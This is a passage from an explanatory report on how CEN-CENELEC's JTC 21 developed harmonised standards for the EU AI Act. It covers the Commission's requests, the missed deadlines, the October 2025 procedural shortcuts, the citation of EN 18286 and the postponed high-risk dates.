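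The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process. She also found that standards undergo a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, and noted that the Commission was working to involve more of civil society. She was less satisfied with transparency, which she stressed was important for measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for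 AI* (2026), whose title emphasises the request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission but does not establish that JTC 21 is open or balanced. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit, so she could judge only how the Commission had supervised them. Her suggestions to the Commission are not binding.

The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. The Commission could also ask for a public breakdown of the experts by employer, either in a future request or as a condition of a grant. CEN and CENELEC might refuse, but asking would not interfere with the technical content of a standard.

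## Taking on the AI Act request and delivering the first standard

JTC 21 worked for almost two years without a formal request from the Commission. Commission officials followed its meetings from the start, and talks about which standards the AI Act would need had begun by March 2022. On 22 May 2023 the Commission adopted its first standardisation request for AI, C(2023)3215 (M/593), which CEN and CENELEC accepted.

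The Act was still a proposal at that point, so the Commission framed the request as support for "Union policy on artificial intelligence". The early start gave the experts nearly 14 months to work before the EU published the final law on 12 July 2024, but legislators kept changing the text while they were drafting. The committee had a settled law for only about the last nine of the 23 months the Commission allowed.

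The Commission announced in its standardisation programme of February 2024 that it expected to revise the request. The new version took another 16 months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 and known as M/613, repealed the first request and replaced it with one for harmonised standards that match the final Act.

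### What the Commission asked for

Both requests cover the same ten subjects. The table lists each subject with the related articles of the Act and the drafts meant to cover it. The list of drafts is based on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry version of the quality management standard, in which JTC 21 described how its standards fit together ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

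| Subject | Article | Drafts as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, supported by prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record-keeping through logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, supported by prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18229-2, supported by prEN ISO/IEC 23282 (language) and prEN 18281 (computer vision) |
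| Robustness | 15(4) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | prEN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate framework |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The 2025 request also sets conditions for the standards' content. Where applicable, they must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", so general advice to consider a risk is not enough. They may not contradict the Act's definitions, and they must share one set of terms. Each standard needs an annex showing which clauses address which legal requirements. The Commission explained that accuracy means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, and that statistical accuracy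 is only one possible measure of this.

CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every three months and explain how they involved small firms and societal groups, kept the standards in line with fundamental rights and data protection law, and took account of ETSI's work. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the reports were due every six months. That was probably the interval under the 2023 request, since CEN and CENELEC sent a half-yearly report in September 2024.

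### Why JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI. It was the obvious candidate for Article 17 because companies could use it worldwide and adopting it would have spared JTC 21 from writing a new standard.

Under the 2025 request, a harmonised standard may draw on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

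ISO management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation usually weighs it against its own objectives. In the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejected a small number of disabled applicants, a company could rate this as a minor risk to its business, but under the Act it would have to judge the risk by the harm to the applicants. The two approaches partly overlap, since organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 also assess effects on individuals and society. But Article 17 makes the Act's risk management system part of the quality management system, so a different idea of risk would have affected the whole standard.

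JTC 21 still reused much of the international text. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the two correspond on scope, planning, support and performance evaluation. The clauses with no counterpart, which matter most to a regulator, cover the strategy for complying with the law and the control of a system in operation, including suppliers, monitoring and serious incidents. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore done part of the work but still has to add these.

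Only two of the ten numbered drafts in the table have an ISO/IEC number. In early 2021, the Focus Group's leadership had expected to endorse most of SC 42's standards.

### Two missed deadlines

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. The table compares this with other estimates, all counted from 22 May 2023.

| Basis | Time allowed or taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 request | 23 months | April 2025 |
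| JTC 21 business plan, fastest case | 3 years | May 2026 |
| First standard, actual adoption | Just under 3 years 2 months | July 2026 |
| Average the Commission hopes to reach through reform | 4 years | May 2027 |
| JTC 21 business plan, slowest case | 5 years | May 2028 |
| Current average, according to the Commission | 6 years | May 2029 |

By these figures, the deadline was never realistic. It allowed 13 months less than the committee's best case, even though the subject was new and the law unfinished. The first standard was more than a year late but quick compared with the usual pace. This does not absolve the committee of responsibility for the delay, since the table includes only one of its standards. CEN and CENELEC could also have refused the request or asked for more time before accepting it.

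They reported significant delays in September 2024. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials from the European Commission's digital department and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts. According to the Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

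The new request did little to fix the timetable. The Commission adopted it on 23 June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, and set a new deadline of 31 August, 69 days later. CEN and CENELEC missed that one too. The request gave them two months just to submit an updated work plan, and their final report was due on 31 August, before the first three-monthly report would have been due. The Commission may have chosen that date because the main high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026 and companies needed time to prepare.

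### The shortcuts of October 2025

The Technical Boards intervened at a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The boards also decided that a standard would skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

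The boards argued that the Act created an urgent demand for standards and that they had to balance speed against inclusiveness. They pointed out that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, and that the measures were temporary. Dropping the formal vote also looks like a small loss, because it comes too late for technical changes.

The shortcut also skips the revision that normally comes before that vote, which is the larger loss. A national body that finds a serious but fixable flaw during the enquiry must either vote against the whole draft or accept the flaw in the first edition. If the Commission cites that edition, companies can rely on the flawed clause until a new version replaces it. The Commission can refuse to cite the standard or restrict the citation, but a refusal would use up the time the shortcut had saved.

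The drafting group is easier to defend, because large committees are bad at drafting text and the working groups still see the result. However, they see it when its basic approach is difficult to change, which is hardest on organisations that rely on a single expert in a working group. The fairness of the arrangement depends heavily on who sits in the drafting group and how seriously it takes the final comments.

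Both measures could reduce the delay, but the boards were still aiming for a date after August 2026, when the main high-risk rules were due to start under the law as it then stood.

### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

The quality management standard was further along than the six delayed drafts. It was the first of the AI Act standards to reach public enquiry, which opened on 30 October 2025 according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

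The members probably then held a formal vote, though this is not certain. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 at iTeh, an online standards shop, lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" with the date 11 June 2026. The gap of more than seven months after the enquiry opened also suggests a vote, because it left time to revise the text. But the entry gives no vote count, and the stage name could also cover an approval without a separate ballot.

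CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and published it as EN 18286:2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The assessment and citation took only three months. The Commission's early involvement probably helped, since its officials had attended the meetings and reviewed a draft against the checklist they planned to use for the final text.

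The standard applies to providers of any size in any sector. In the enquiry draft, a provider first has to work out which legal requirements apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. It then needs procedures for design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, "quality" includes what customers expect. For this standard, JTC 21 changed the meaning to meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

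An annex recommends consulting the people a system may affect, starting before design and development. The annex is only informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

### What the first standard covers

Annex ZA links the clauses of the standard to the articles of the AI Act. In CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, which may differ in detail from the published edition, the coverage was as follows:

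- All 13 elements of a quality management system in Article 17(1) are covered. The element on risk management counts only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9.
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after it reaches the market, is covered.
- Only the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, is covered.
- Article 17(2), which makes the effort proportionate to the size of the provider, is not covered.

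The last two points fall short of what the Commission had asked for. It wanted the other standards, especially this one, to cover Article 11 in full, so the rest of that article has to be covered elsewhere. It also wanted the quality management standard to reflect the costs and circumstances of small firms. The draft's introduction allows for the provider's size, but a small firm that applies the standard in a lighter form gets no presumption that doing so is legally proportionate.

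It is also legally uncertain whether the presumption of conformity under Article 40 can cover Article 17. In the 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Yet under Annex ZA, the presumption also covers Article 17. By citing the standard, the Commission appears to accept this wider reading, but a court might not.

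CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Providers need procedures for all of these, but Annex ZA gives no presumption of conformity with the articles that govern them. A company can now show that it is organised properly, but it still has no cited standard for deciding whether its data are good enough or its system is accurate enough.

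The enquiry draft also shows why a round of corrections is useful. JTC 21 used the number prEN 18284 for both the dataset standard and the conformity assessment framework, and Annex ZA gave the 2025 request the document number of the 2023 one. Both errors are harmless in a draft, but a reference to the wrong standard in a published text could mislead a company about what it has to follow.

### New dates for the high-risk rules

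The Technical Boards had promised the full set of standards in the fourth quarter of 2026. On 21 October, European Parliament Research reported that one standard had been cited and the rest were still under development.

By then the legislators had changed the timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the delayed standards as a reason for amending the Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, so JTC 21 was not the only cause of the postponement. European Parliament Research dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May, but the text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives 16 June for the Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before the main high-risk rules had been due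 to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Fixed dates are more predictable for companies, and they put more pressure on the committee, because another delay in the standards will not automatically push the dates back.

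EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, even with the extra time, a draft has to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited before the Annex III rules apply, and companies would then have no time to implement it. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the process.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace this one if the remaining work runs past that date.

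### Guidance, common specifications and reform

The Commission has two fallbacks if the standards do not arrive. It can issue guidance, which is quick to produce but gives companies no presumption of conformity. It can also adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, under Article 41 of the Act, and companies that follow them get the presumption. Article 41 allows common specifications when, among other cases, requested standards miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable time.

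In February 2026 the European Commission said that it was not planning common specifications but could use guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. This was a sensible order of preference, because the people best able to write the specifications are largely the ones already working in JTC 21, and a rival text would divide their time. But if the standards are merely late, waiting until they are finished to reconsider could leave too little time to write anything else.

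In its policy brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned that extending common specifications to more EU laws before the wider reform of standard-setting could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also noted that an unresolved copyright question affects whether such specifications can be freely accessible and compatible with international standards.

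The European Commission (2025) announced the reform in January 2025, before the AI standards missed their first deadline, and named delays in standard-setting as a major barrier in the single market. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reported in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the proposal would form part of a wider "European Product Act", alongside changes to the EU's general product rules and market surveillance.

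According to Adach, the October 2026 proposal would add a Chief Standardisation Officer, a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Some of these changes address problems that JTC 21 has had, but they come too late for the current standards. Faster procedures alone would not have been enough to meet the original timetable. Even at the four-year average the Commission hopes for, the AI standards would have been ready in May 2027, two years after the first deadline.

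Neither request covers general-purpose AI models, and standards for them are further behind. If the Commission requested them in January 2027 and the work took four years, they would be ready in January 2031.
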